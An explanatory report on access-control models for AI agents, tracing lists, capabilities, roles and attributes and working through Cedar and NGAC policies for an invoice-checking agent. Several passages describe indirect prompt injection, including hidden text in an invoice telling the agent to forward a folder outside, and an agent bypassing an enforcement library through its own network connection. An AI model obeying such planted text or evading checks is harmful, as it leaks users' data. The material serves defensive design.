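# Attribute-Based and Capability-Based Access Control for AI Agents

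## What does access control decide, and how does an AI agent differ from a user?

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides whether to allow a request from a person or program, such as a request to read a file, send a message or make a payment. Any system that serves several people needs some form of it, because those people should rarely all have the same powers. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses. A reservations clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. Boarding staff may also print a flight's full passenger list. The airline might want to keep that list from the clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

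There are two broad ways to decide whether to allow a request. An attribute-based system looks up facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances, and applies rules to them. A capability-based system checks an unforgeable grant that arrives with the request. Both ideas long predate AI agents, but agents have made the choice between them more urgent. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (2026), a working-group draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, is probably the strongest statement of the case against the older identity-based approach. It says that agents "completely break" the assumptions of conventional access control. Its contributors have a stake in the answer (one of them, Alan Karp, has argued for capability-style designs since at least 2009), so the claim should be tested rather than assumed.

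### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a table general enough to represent almost every permission scheme then in use. Each row belongs to a principal, which here means a person, organisation or program whose authority the system represents and can hold to account. (Lampson's own rows are "domains", the protected contexts in which programs run.) Each column belongs to a resource. The cell where they meet holds the operations that this principal may perform on that resource. Here is a small one for an imaginary company:

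| | Invoice folder | Payroll file | Alice's mail account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | read, write | read | read, send |
| **Bob** | none | read, write | none |
| **Carol** | read | none | none |

A real company's table would have thousands of rows and perhaps millions of columns, with nearly every cell empty. Lampson pointed out that storing such a table whole is impractical, so systems store it in pieces, and the main design question is how to divide it.

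Storing the table by column gives each resource its own list, called an access-control list (ACL). The invoice folder's ACL reads "Alice: read, write; Carol: read". Storing the table by row gives each principal a set of grants. Alice has one for reading and writing the invoice folder, one for reading the payroll file and one for using her mail account. Each grant is a capability, an unforgeable reference or token that names a resource and carries the right to use it in a stated way. Saltzer and Schroeder compared a capability to a ticket, and called the two designs list-oriented and ticket-oriented.

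As the University of Texas lecture *Storing the ACM* notes, a system can also keep the matrix implicitly, storing rules from which it works out any cell on demand instead of storing the cells themselves. The rule "Members of the finance department may read invoices during working hours" fills in many cells at once, including the correct ones for employees who join later. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) works this way. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define it as deciding a request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against policy. Roles and attributes came after simple user lists, largely so that administrators would not have to edit cells one by one.

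The rows and columns of the matrix hold the same facts, so the choice between lists and capabilities would hardly matter if the matrix never changed. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, rejects the common textbook conclusion that the two are equivalent. Lecture slides from Purdue University explain that both can represent a static matrix, but they change state differently. Suppose Carol wants her assistant to read the invoice folder for an afternoon. With lists, someone with permission to edit the folder's list has to add the assistant, so the system must already have a name for him. With capabilities, Carol can give him a copy of her read grant, if the system lets her, and whoever manages the folder doesn't need to know who he is.

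Most of the difficulty in access control for AI agents comes from changes in permissions, which early papers on access control already addressed. Lampson attached a "copy flag" to each permission in the matrix, a single bit that determines whether the holder may give that permission to others. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there is any way that O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's cell in the matrix, then whether he can change the permissions on file X, then whether he can change who may change them, and so on up. They judged that provisions for changing permissions matter at least as much as the permissions in place at a given moment.

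### From a name to a decision

People use "login", "permission" and "access" loosely, and the looseness hides four separate steps.

Identification is a claim about who is asking. On the time-sharing systems that Saltzer and Schroeder described, a user typed a name. Authentication is the check on that claim, in their case a password that only the named person should know. Authorization, as they used the word, is the granting of permission: somebody puts "read" in Carol's cell. The access decision comes last, when Carol actually asks for the folder and the system has to allow or refuse that one request. (Many later writers use "authorization" for the decision as well, which is a pity, because the grant and the request can be months apart.)

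Lampson illustrated how a program can use a reliable name. Program A, whose system-assigned name is 6389, sends program B the numbers 31, 45 and 9. B receives 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the first number and A cannot alter it, so B can decide what to do for A by checking that number. Anyone may know the name, since knowing it doesn't help them impersonate A.

A capability changes these steps. The system must still check that nobody has forged or altered the token, but a genuine token is itself evidence of permission, so in the purest designs the system need not check who holds it. Many practical designs do so anyway, either to keep a record or to make stolen tokens useless.

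Whichever model is in use, two components handle each access request. The policy enforcement point intercepts the request and holds it until the policy decision point determines whether to allow it. The two may be functions in one program or run on separate machines. Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as a wall around each object, with one door and a guard posted at it. The enforcement point is the guard, and the decision point is whatever the guard consults. This arrangement works only if there is no way around the door. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and they were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier answer, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

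They also stated the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or a mistake. Most computer systems usually don't follow this principle. When Alice opens a spreadsheet program, it can usually open every file that she can, even though she wants it to open only one. Security writers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that applies because of who is running the program, without the request having to specify which permission it uses. Ambient authority is convenient, and it is mostly harmless with a spreadsheet program because the program does roughly the same thing every day.

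### What an AI agent does differently

In this report, an AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the tool calls, their order and their arguments. A tool call is a request that makes an outside system read, write, send or run something. The programmer supplies the model, a set of tools and a loop that executes each call the model generates and returns the result to the model. Nobody specifies in advance which calls a task will involve.

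Most agents now reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to an industry group under the Linux Foundation about a year later (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

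The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how a model calls a tool. An application requests a list of tools from each connected server. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, which the application passes to the model. The model then produces a call, such as one to "weather_current" with the location "San Francisco", and the server runs it and returns the current weather. The protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

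In MCP documents, a "capability" usually means a feature that a client or server supports, not a ticket of the kind described above. The specification uses the word in its security sense once, when discussing the identifiers that a server issues for things like a shopping basket. If the server authenticates its callers, such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's permission every time it receives one.

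Companies have long given programs their own accounts, called "service accounts", to run backups, billing jobs and similar tasks. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that a service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, while an agent turns a goal into calls as it goes, lets the results influence its later choices, and delegates subtasks. An administrator can study a backup job and grant the access it uses, but there is no fixed list of what an agent will use. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, and that another component has to decide whether to allow it.

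Several properties of agents affect that decision. An agent may exist for only minutes or seconds. DIF's draft argues that creating an account or an ACL entry for each one therefore does not scale. It also argues that an agent's own identifier can never be the responsible party, and that responsibility must trace back to whoever set the task. The claim about responsibility seems right, but whether separate entries scale depends on how quickly a system can create and delete them and how many resources that takes, which can be measured.

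No one can fully list in advance the permissions an agent will need. Least privilege requires someone to know what a job needs, but an agent may discover this only by doing the job. In that case, a narrow grant will sometimes block legitimate work, and a grant wide enough never to block it will include much that the task does not need. The available tools also change. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and an MCP server may change its list of tools at any time.

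Agents also act for others and start further agents. The company that deployed the agent, the main agent, a helper agent and the tool itself may all stand between a person's request and its effect. Surapani and colleagues treat all of these as layers of principals, and hold that the useful question at each tool call is whose authority the call exercises, for what task and within what limits. An authenticated agent may still have no legitimate reason to make a particular call. It may also use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, an old failure known as the confused deputy.

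Last, agents read text that strangers wrote. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attackers who plant instructions in an email, a file or a website, hoping that an agent will read them and carry them out. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it. These attacks can work because a language model predicts what comes next from one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between its instructions and the material it reads. Developers can make such attacks harder, but the safe assumption for access control is that any agent may at some point make a request that its user never wanted.

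A human employee can also fall for a forged email, but works slowly, usually has one account for years, and has a job to lose. DIF's draft observes that punishment does not deter an agent, and that a clever prompt may get an agent to reveal a password or token that a person would have kept secret.

### Alice's twelve invoices

The rest of this discussion uses one small example. Alice, from the matrix above, asks an agent to check twelve invoices in one folder and email a one-page summary to Bob. The agent starts three helper agents, gives each four invoices, collects their findings, writes the summary and sends it. The run takes a few minutes, after which all four agents are gone.

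The job requires only permission to read twelve files and send one message to one address. Each helper needs to read only four files and needs no access to email. Alice's own row in the matrix also lets her rewrite the invoices, read the payroll file and send mail to anyone. The simplest way to set up the agent is to run it as Alice, but that gives it all her permissions, and its helpers get them too if it starts them the same way.

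Giving the agents their own permissions adds four rows to the matrix, for principals that are newly created and will exist only briefly. The cells also need finer permissions, because "send" is too coarse when the intended permission is "send one message, to Bob". Surapani and colleagues make the same complaint about permissions commonly used on the web, where a grant to send email typically specifies no recipient or purpose.

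Two complications can arise partway through. The ninth invoice might contain white-on-white text with an instruction to forward the whole folder to an outside address. If the helper that reads it has no email access, it cannot obey directly, but it can pass the instruction up to the main agent, which has that access. The seventh invoice might refer to a purchase order in a different folder. The helper has a good reason to open it, but Alice never mentioned it. An attribute-based system would look for a rule that covers the case, perhaps one that lets invoice-checking tasks read purchase orders. A capability system would refuse until someone who already held a grant for that file passed one on.

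## How did access control move from user lists to roles and attributes?

Engineers built access control for shared mainframes, then for military secrets, and later for hospitals and banks whose staff kept changing. They did not have AI agents in mind. Each new model fixed a problem with an earlier one. The usual account goes from user lists to roles to attributes, roughly the order in which organisations adopted them. It leaves out capabilities, which are older than the formal models of both roles and attributes.

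### Lists, capabilities and labels

In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, and the most pressing need was to stop users from interfering with each other's work. *From ABAC to ZBAC* (Karp, Haury and Davis, 2009) describes the natural solution of tying each permission to a user's identity. CTSS, an early time-sharing system at MIT, did this with the name each user gave at login, and Lampson treated the access-control list as a generalisation of that scheme.

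Capabilities appeared at almost the same time. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter from Henry Levy's history of the subject, credits Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word in 1966, though a few earlier machines had something similar. Dennis and Van Horn described a hypothetical operating system in which every computation ran with a list of capabilities and could not refer to anything outside that list.

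By 1971, many systems already combined access lists with capabilities. In Lampson's example, the system checks the access list once, when a program opens a file, and then gives the program a capability to use for every later read or write. Operating systems still do this, so capabilities are still in use, though users don't see them.

Neither design controls copies. If Alice may read the payroll file, she can copy its contents into her own file and let anyone read the copy. *Access Control Evolution and Prospects* (Sandhu, 2019) calls this the core drawback of letting the holder of information decide who sees it.

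Military researchers addressed this problem with labels. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model at MITRE, a defence research organisation, in which every file has a classification and every user has a clearance. A program running at Secret can read files marked Secret or lower, but it can't write to anything lower, so a copy of a Secret document stays Secret whatever its owner wants. These controls are "mandatory" because no individual user can waive them. The US Department of Defense wrote them into its 1983 security criteria, known as the Orange Book.

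Labels stop direct copying but not every leak. A program could still signal a secret to an accomplice by filling and emptying a shared disk, and a reader can sometimes infer a secret from facts that aren't secret. Sandhu also calls the labels too strict. A program running at Secret can't write a memo to an unclassified folder, even if the memo contains nothing sensitive. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, reported that hardly anyone outside the military used the labels. The idea may be due for a revival, though. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that restrictions which travel with data could stop an agent from evading a confidential document's restrictions by summarising it.

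### Roles

Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought that the owner-controlled access companies and civilian agencies relied on didn't suit those organizations either. Employees of a hospital or bank don't own the records they work with, so it makes little sense for each employee to decide who else may see them. In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as doctor or teller, and then assigns people to roles. A doctor may prescribe medicine but can't pass that permission to a nurse.

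In their formal version, a subject *s* can carry out a transaction *t* (an operation bound to particular data) only if *s* has an active role, *s* is authorised to take that role, and the role allows *t*. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee access, because a system can add others. For example, a trainee might hold the supervisor role with some of its transactions switched off.

Roles require fewer entries than access lists. If forty clerks each need the same thirty permissions, access lists need 1,200 entries. A role needs seventy, forty for the clerks' memberships and thirty for the permissions. Each new clerk adds one entry instead of thirty.

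Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered roles "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high staff turnover. Churn, the rate at which principals, their tasks and their permissions appear and vanish, was therefore originally an argument for an identity-based model. But roles handle only one kind of churn, which is change in the people who hold them. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) relied on roles being more stable than the people in them, because an organisation's activities usually change less often than its staff. They cited a study of 28 organisations in which the permissions attached to roles changed more slowly than the roles' membership.

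Roles suit a clerk's job because it continues when one clerk replaces another. But the helper agent's job of reading four of Alice's invoices lasts only a few minutes. A company could create a permanent "invoice checker" role for all such helpers, but then each of them could read every invoice.

Sandhu and colleagues defined a family of four RBAC models. The base model lets a user activate only the roles a session needs. The second adds inheritance of permissions between roles. The third instead adds constraints to the base model, such as barring anyone from holding two roles that should check each other. The fourth combines inheritance and constraints. Sandhu and colleagues treated a user as a human being but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". They also excluded from RBAC's scope any control over sequences of operations, such as the steps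 between a purchase request and a purchase order, although an agent's work consists largely of such sequences.

Role-based access control (RBAC) became popular. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank*, by Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, describes a deployment at a bank that, according to NIST, had over 50,000 employees and 1,400 branches. NIST also reports that an American standards body adopted RBAC as an industry standard in 2004.

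The best-known failure of RBAC is role explosion. *Role Explosion*, documentation from the identity-management software vendor Evolveum, describes a bank that has tellers, supervisors and branch directors in London, Berlin and Bratislava. If permissions depend on both job and city, the bank needs nine roles instead of three. With twenty cities it needs sixty, and distinguishing trainees from permanent staff would double that. Evolveum warns that a company with a thousand employees can easily end up with a few thousand roles.

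This problem gets worse across company boundaries. A role at one company often carries nearly, but not exactly, the same rights as its counterpart at a partner company, and Karp and colleagues say that administrators responded by creating even more roles to cover the differences.

Employees also keep permissions they no longer need. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, by Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, describes a 2007 field study of retail and investment banks. To get a new or transferred employee working quickly, people often asked for a copy of the permissions of whoever in the department had the most. IT staff joked that they could trace someone's career from that person's accumulated permissions. Bank staff cited cases in which 50 to 90 per cent of the people with access to a data store also had old access they no longer needed, though these figures are anecdotal.

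### Attributes and later repairs

*The Authorization Leap from Rights to Attributes* (Sandhu, 2012) described the feeling among practitioners as "We are using RBAC because there is nothing better at the moment." ABAC was the leading candidate to replace or supplement it. Under ABAC, a single rule that tellers may open accounts at their own branch replaces a separate teller role for every city. Rules can also depend on conditions that roles handle badly, such as the time of day or whether a nurse has completed recent privacy training. XACML, a standard language for writing such rules, already existed by then.

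ABAC rules also cover new users, as the finance-department rule did. NIST's 2014 *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (Hu et al.) lists accommodating the "unanticipated" user among the main benefits of ABAC. This matters for agents because a new agent doesn't necessarily need new entries on every resource, although a person or system still has to give it the right attributes.

Under ABAC, two organisations can use the same rule only if they agree on what its attributes mean. Karp and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency spent considerable time reaching such an agreement within the Department of Defense alone. The participants settled on thirteen attributes, mostly about the user's identity, such as email address and first, middle and last name. Attributes like a middle name are of little use in writing access policies.

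In 2012, Sandhu worried that when many parties manage attributes independently, some values would be wrong or forged and the combined decisions might conflict. He expected organisations to adopt ABAC anyway because its benefits were too attractive to pass up, and he called on researchers to develop models that would let them do so safely. His 2019 slides date RBAC's arrival to 1995 but give only question marks for ABAC's.

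Usage control, which Park and Sandhu formalised in 2004, treats access as continuing after the first decision. Wei and Xiong summarise its additions as obligations, attributes that change through use, and continuing checks. For example, a system might allow ten viewings of a film, count each one, and block the eleventh. Usage control suits long-running agent tasks fairly well, but it remained mostly a research model. In 2012, Sandhu listed owner-controlled access, labels and roles as the only models with meaningful practical traction.

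Relationship-based control derives permission from links between people and things. Google's Zanzibar, described publicly in 2019, is the best-known example. It stores facts such as "Alice can edit folder F" and "document D is in folder F", and derives from them that Alice can edit document D. This fits shared documents much better than roles do, because every user has a different set of folders and collaborators. It still needs a stored link for each newcomer, so a helper agent has no access until someone records its relationship to Alice or the files. Sandhu considers relationship-based control and ABAC "not that different".

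OAuth came from the web, where sites that wanted to import a user's contacts used to ask for the user's email password, which gave them access to the whole account. With OAuth, the user instead approves a token with a limited scope. The token is already a grant sent with the request, but it is often broad, such as permission to send email to any recipient. Wei and Xiong point out that the mail service then checks only that the token is valid, so every check passes and none enforces what the user asked for.

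Zero trust removed the assumption that requests from inside a company's network are safe, so the system checks every request, wherever it comes from. An agent with valid credentials but bad instructions will still pass those checks.

### The argument for deciding by authorization

Karp and colleagues, writing in the middle of these developments, thought that lists, roles and attributes shared a fault. In all three models, the requester proves their name, role or attributes, and the service uses that proof to decide what they may do. They grouped the three as authentication-based access control. In their alternative, authorization-based access control (ZBAC), the requester sends the permission itself with the request.

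One objection to the older models is that they rely on ambient authority. Suppose a user wants to copy file A over file B but types the names in the wrong order. She has permission to read and write both files, so the system overwrites A. If the command carried only permission to read A and write B, it would fail.

ZBAC still requires authentication. Users log in at their own organisation, which can consider identity, role or attributes when it decides which authorizations to issue. The outside service then has to check only that the authorization is genuine and valid. Attributes can still play a large part in access decisions, but the organisation evaluates them before the request instead of during it.

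"From ABAC to ZBAC" examines services that cross organisational boundaries, with a US Navy system as the main case. It was meant to start a technical discussion, and it describes its comments as "not general critiques" of the older models, which "still have their place" depending on a system's requirements and risks. It acknowledges that its two labels are imprecise, since many authentication-based systems use authorizations internally where the user never sees them, and it sets aside versions of the older models that had already borrowed parts of ZBAC. Its evidence consists of worked examples and a comparison table, with no measurements of cost or error. These limits don't make the argument wrong, but anyone who applies it to AI agents is extending it, and has to show that agents resemble the partner organisations it discusses.

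The paper's subtitle, "The Evolution of Access Control Models", also suggests a sequence that doesn't match the dates. An authorization sent with the request is very close to the capability of 1966. Karp and colleagues themselves cite an earlier demonstration of ZBAC in e-speak, a Hewlett-Packard system whose documentation dates from 2001, well before ABAC had an agreed definition. The progression from lists to roles to attributes to authorizations may be a good argument about which problems each model solves, but the idea that newer models replace older ones doesn't support it.

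With enough effort, most of these models can imitate most of the others, so claims that one model contains the others don't settle much either. Karp and colleagues call the identity, role and attribute models "degenerate cases" of ZBAC. Sandhu argued in 2012 that attributes can represent lists, labels and roles, and he stated in his 2019 slides that RBAC can be configured to reproduce owner-controlled access and labels. The models differ in how much work a change takes and who has to do it.

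### Why lists and roles won

Most organisations ended up with lists and roles, even though capabilities came so early. I think most of the evidence suggests this was because of what employers wanted, but that evidence is circumstantial.

Capabilities are convenient because a holder can pass one on without asking anyone, but employers mostly saw that as a defect. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's definition of RBAC forbids passing permissions on, and many of the 28 organisations in a study cited by Sandhu and colleagues preferred to control access centrally.

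Organisations also need to review who has access to what. An access list shows directly who can read a file. With pure capabilities, someone would have to track down every copy to find out. Sandhu and colleagues wanted it to be about equally easy to find out who holds a role and what the role permits. In the banks that Sinclair and colleagues visited, reviewing access was also a legal matter, because auditors enforcing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act treated unnecessary access as a weakness.

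Hardware and products pushed the same way. Lampson noted that most machines of his time lacked the protected storage that capabilities need, so the operating system had to simulate it. By the mid-1990s, buyers could get roles or something close to them in Oracle's database, Novell's NetWare and Windows NT. (For what it's worth, NIST credits its own RBAC research with saving industry $1.1 billion.)

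Agents weaken only some of these reasons. A company that runs thousands of agents still wants central control, and probably wants reviews more than ever. But it can no longer assume that new principals and new jobs are rare enough for an administrator to spend a few minutes on each.

### The assumptions that agents break

Wei and Xiong tell the same history with a different question in mind. For each generation of access control, they name an assumption that its designers could safely make and that agents break. Their lineage, slightly simplified, looks like this:

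| Generation | Assumption | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| **Matrices and capabilities (1966–76)** | Trusted code fixes the set of possible requests | The model's output determines the requests |
| **Labels (1973–89)** | Labels stay with the data before and after use | Labels must survive rewriting by a model and delegation to other agents |
| **Roles (1992–2001)** | Code running under a role behaves as expected | The agent interprets the role anew for each plan |
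| **Attributes and usage control (2004–14)** | Attributes are fresh and each decision is local | One plan links decisions across times and services |
| **OAuth and zero trust (2012–20)** | Deployed software is the unit of trust | That software writes its own requests, partly from untrusted text |

The first row lists capabilities among the models that agents break. Karp and colleagues attributed the problem to how a service checks a request, which sending an authorization can fix. But Wei and Xiong think the problem is where the request comes from, which no method of checking changes.

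An agent that has to draft a report from approved records could write it locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. Under the second plan, the agent needs exactly the permission to send the records out, so granting it satisfies least privilege. The grant is still excessive, because the first plan would have produced the report without disclosing anything. Whoever grants the permission therefore has to judge the agent's plan as well as the call.

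The first row slightly overstates how much the early designers trusted code. Lampson was planning for programs that distrust each other, and for unfinished programs that might give access away. Karp and colleagues likewise observed that people usually run somebody else's program on a third party's data, and that either could be malicious. The new difficulty is narrower than the table suggests. Unlike a backup job, an agent has no fixed list of needed permissions until it has chosen a plan. A capability for four invoices will still stop Alice's helper from opening a fifth, but it provides no way to check whether four was the right number.

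## How does an attribute-based decision work?

An attribute is a named fact with a value, such as "department = finance". An attribute-based system decides a request by checking whether the relevant attributes make a policy true. Let *s* stand for the subject who makes the request, *r* for the resource, *a* for the action and *e* for the environment, which means circumstances such as the time of day. If A(*s*) is the set of attribute values that *s* has, and likewise for the others, then

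allow(*s*, *r*, *a*, *e*) = *f*(A(*s*), A(*r*), A(*a*), A(*e*))

Here *f* is the policy, a Boolean function that returns either true or false. The system looks up the facts, evaluates the policy on them, and allows the request only if the result is true.

Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards*, give a hospital rule as an example:

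role(*s*) = doctor AND ward(*s*) = ward(*r*) AND (*a* = read OR *a* = write)

For example, a rule can let any doctor read or write any record from their own ward without naming individual doctors. Because *f* receives only attribute values, it must give the same answer for any two doctors on the same ward.

Sources differ on whether an action has attributes, A(*a*). The 2014 NIST guide holds that it does not, because the only candidate is the operation's name, which would be redundant. XACML, the oldest ABAC standard, does give actions attributes. The difference matters for tool calls. A call to send an email has a recipient, a subject line and perhaps an attachment, and a useful rule about email has to refer to at least some of these.

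### One request, step by step

Suppose that helper 2, one of Alice's three helper agents, asks to read invoice 7. In the XACML architecture that Ferraiolo and colleagues describe, the request goes through these steps:

1. The policy enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the file store. It writes a request that lists the attributes it already knows, such as the helper's identifier, the action "read" and the file's name.
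2. The policy decision point receives this request and searches the policy store for policies that apply to it.
3. If a policy refers to an attribute that the request lacks, the decision point has it fetched from an attribute source. There may be several of these, such as a staff directory, the file's own metadata and a clock.
4. The decision point evaluates the policies and sends back its answer.
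5. The enforcement point either fetches the invoice or returns an error.

Administrators write the policies through one interface and usually manage attributes through another. Ferraiolo and colleagues observe that different people often do the two jobs without coordinating.

Systems for AI agents use the same parts with small changes. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the enforcement point is a software library that wraps each tool and requests a decision before every call. The decision point can also return a third answer, which holds the call until a person approves it. For each decision, the system records the call's input, the result of every rule and the policy version.

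*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) compares four places to put the enforcement point, including a library, the MCP connection and the agent's outgoing network traffic. The choice affects which calls are checked as well as speed. A library catches only the calls that go through it, so an agent that can open its own network connection can bypass it. This would violate the long-standing requirement that every request pass through the enforcement point.

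### A policy for the invoices

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services whose rules read almost like English. Here is a short policy for Alice's job in a similar syntax:

```
// Reading: an agent may read the invoices on its list.
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when {
    principal.task == "invoice-check" &&
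    resource.kind == "invoice" &&
    principal.assigned.contains(resource) &&
    context.time < principal.expires
};

// Payroll: no agent may do anything with payroll files.
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
    principal.kind == "agent" &&
    resource.kind == "payroll"
};
```

"&&" means "and", and "context" holds the facts about the environment. Helper 2 asks to read invoice 7, finds a reference to a purchase order in it, and asks to read that as well.

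| Attribute | Read invoice 7 | Read purchase order 31 |
|---|---|---|
| **principal.kind** | agent | agent |
| **principal.task** | invoice-check | invoice-check |
| **principal.assigned** | invoices 5, 6, 7, 8 | invoices 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| **principal.expires** | 10:15 | 10:15 |
| **resource.kind** | invoice | purchase-order |
| **context.time** | 10:04 | 10:05 |
| **Decision** | allow | deny |

For invoice 7, all four conditions of the reading rule hold: the task matches, the file is an invoice, it is on the helper's list, and 10:04 is before 10:15. The payroll rule doesn't apply because the file isn't a payroll file. One rule permits the request and none forbids it, so the answer is "allow".

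For the purchase order, the reading rule fails at its second condition, and Cedar stops evaluating that rule there. The payroll rule doesn't apply either. No rule forbids the request, but Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

The helper had a good reason to ask, so an administrator might add a rule that lets invoice-checking agents read purchase orders. The same request would then succeed without any change to the helper or the file. But every other invoice-checking agent in the company could also read every purchase order.

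The reading rule avoids this only because of the attribute "assigned", which lists four files. Somebody has to write that list for each helper, and it looks a lot like a set of permissions. If the administrator dropped the attribute, nobody would have to write the lists, but each helper could read all the company's invoices. For a task this specific, it is therefore hard to write an attribute-based rule that is both narrow and easy to maintain.

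Sending the summary to Bob needs another rule, which would compare the recipient in the context with Bob's address. Limiting the agent to one message is harder because a Cedar policy cannot change anything when it runs, so it cannot count the messages sent. The application has to keep the count and supply it as an attribute.

### XACML, NGAC and Cedar

XACML stands for Extensible Access Control Markup Language. OASIS, a standards body, published the first version in 2003 and a draft of version 4.0 in February 2026. In version 3.0, rules sit inside policies, and policies can sit inside larger policy sets. Each of these can have a target, a simple test of whether it is relevant to the request. A relevant rule then checks its conditions and returns Permit or Deny. The result is NotApplicable if nothing matches and Indeterminate if an error occurs.

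When rules conflict, XACML applies a combining algorithm chosen by the policy's author. Ferraiolo and colleagues illustrate this with a policy for hospital records. One rule denies access to doctors and interns from a ward other than the patient's, and another permits doctors to read or write the records of patients in critical condition. If a doctor from ward 2 asks for the record of a critical patient in ward 1, the first rule returns Deny and the second returns Permit. The policy uses the "permit-overrides" algorithm, so the doctor gets the record, but would be refused it under "deny-overrides".

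XACML policies can also attach obligations to a decision. An obligation is an instruction that the enforcement point must carry out before or after it acts on the decision, such as stamping "DRAFT" on a document before delivering it, or emailing Alice's manager after refusing Alice a file. The standard doesn't provide the code for these actions, so the developers of each application have to write it.

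Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), which grew out of a NIST project that began in 2003, has no rules in this sense. It stores policy as a graph. Users belong to containers called user attributes, files and other objects belong to containers called object attributes, and the object containers belong to policy classes, which are broad groupings such as "Finance Records". A link called an association runs from a user attribute to an object attribute and carries a set of rights. For helper 2 and invoice 7, the graph might contain these links:

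```
helper 2 → Batch 2 Checkers ---{read}--- Batch 2 ← invoice 7
Batch 2 → Finance Records
```

An arrow means "belongs to". The path from the helper through the association to the invoice yields permission to read, subject to a condition about policy classes. A user *u* has the right *x* over an object *o* only if, for every policy class that contains *o*, there is an association such that:

- *u* belongs to its user attribute
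- *o* belongs to its object attribute
- that object attribute belongs to the policy class
- *x* is among its rights.

If an administrator also places invoice 7 in a policy class called "Client Secrets", helper 2 immediately loses access to it until an association within "Client Secrets" also grants reading. This lets several policies apply at once. NGAC also has prohibitions, which override any permission that a path grants.

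Unlike XACML's obligations, which are instructions, NGAC's obligations change the graph after an event. For example, when a program reads a Top Secret file, an obligation can bar that program from writing anywhere outside the Top Secret container, while its user can still write elsewhere through another program. According to Ferraiolo and colleagues, XACML doesn't separate what a program may do from what its user may do. That separation would let the system restrict an agent running on Alice's behalf without restricting Alice.

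On the other hand, NGAC doesn't directly support environment attributes. The condition that 10:04 is before 10:15 has no obvious place in the graph, so something else would have to delete helper 2's links at 10:15. NGAC can also need more entries. An XACML rule that compares a doctor's ward with a patient's stays the same however many wards there are, but NGAC needs further associations for each new ward. (The comparison favours NGAC in many respects. Ferraiolo belonged to the NGAC working group, which the document discloses, and NIST had outside reviewers check the drafts.)

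Cedar is closer to XACML, but its designers removed most of XACML's choices. Every policy either permits or forbids. Cedar finds the policies that evaluate to true for a request, then allows the request if at least one of them permits it and none forbids it. Otherwise, it denies the request. Policy authors can't choose a different combining algorithm, and the order of the policies makes no difference. The language has no general loops, so evaluation always finishes.

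Cutler and colleagues proved these properties of the design in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They then ran the real software and the Lean model on many random inputs and compared the results, which uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error during evaluation. This is safe for a permitting rule, since the worst result is a refusal, but it can be unsafe for a forbidding rule. If a payroll file has no "kind" attribute, for example, the payroll rule above produces an error and is ignored, and a broader rule might then let an agent open the file. Cedar's optional validator catches most such errors in advance by checking each policy against a declared list of the attributes that each type of thing must have. Anyone who relies on forbidding rules should probably always use it.

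### The case for attributes

The main attraction of ABAC, which NIST stresses, is that its rules can cover principals that were unknown when the rules were written. Adding a new agent therefore requires assigning it attributes, but not adding an entry for it to each resource.

Each decision can also take context into account. If a security team raises a company-wide threat level from low to high, that one change can tighten the limits on every agent at once. With a list of names, the team would have to make many edits to get the same result.

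Finally, a change takes effect at the next evaluation. After 10:15, the reading rule is no longer true for helper 2, so nobody has to remember to remove its access.

This last advantage depends on the decision point reading current facts from the right place. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested agents that use EDC, software through which companies share data under contracts. When a company revokes a contract, EDC records this in a separate register, not in the contract itself. Two versions of the access check applied a correct policy to outdated facts. One read only the contract and kept allowing access for the full thirty seconds of the test, across 439 decisions made after the revocation. The other reused each answer for five seconds to save time, and during an outage it kept allowing requests until those seconds ran out.

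### What each decision costs

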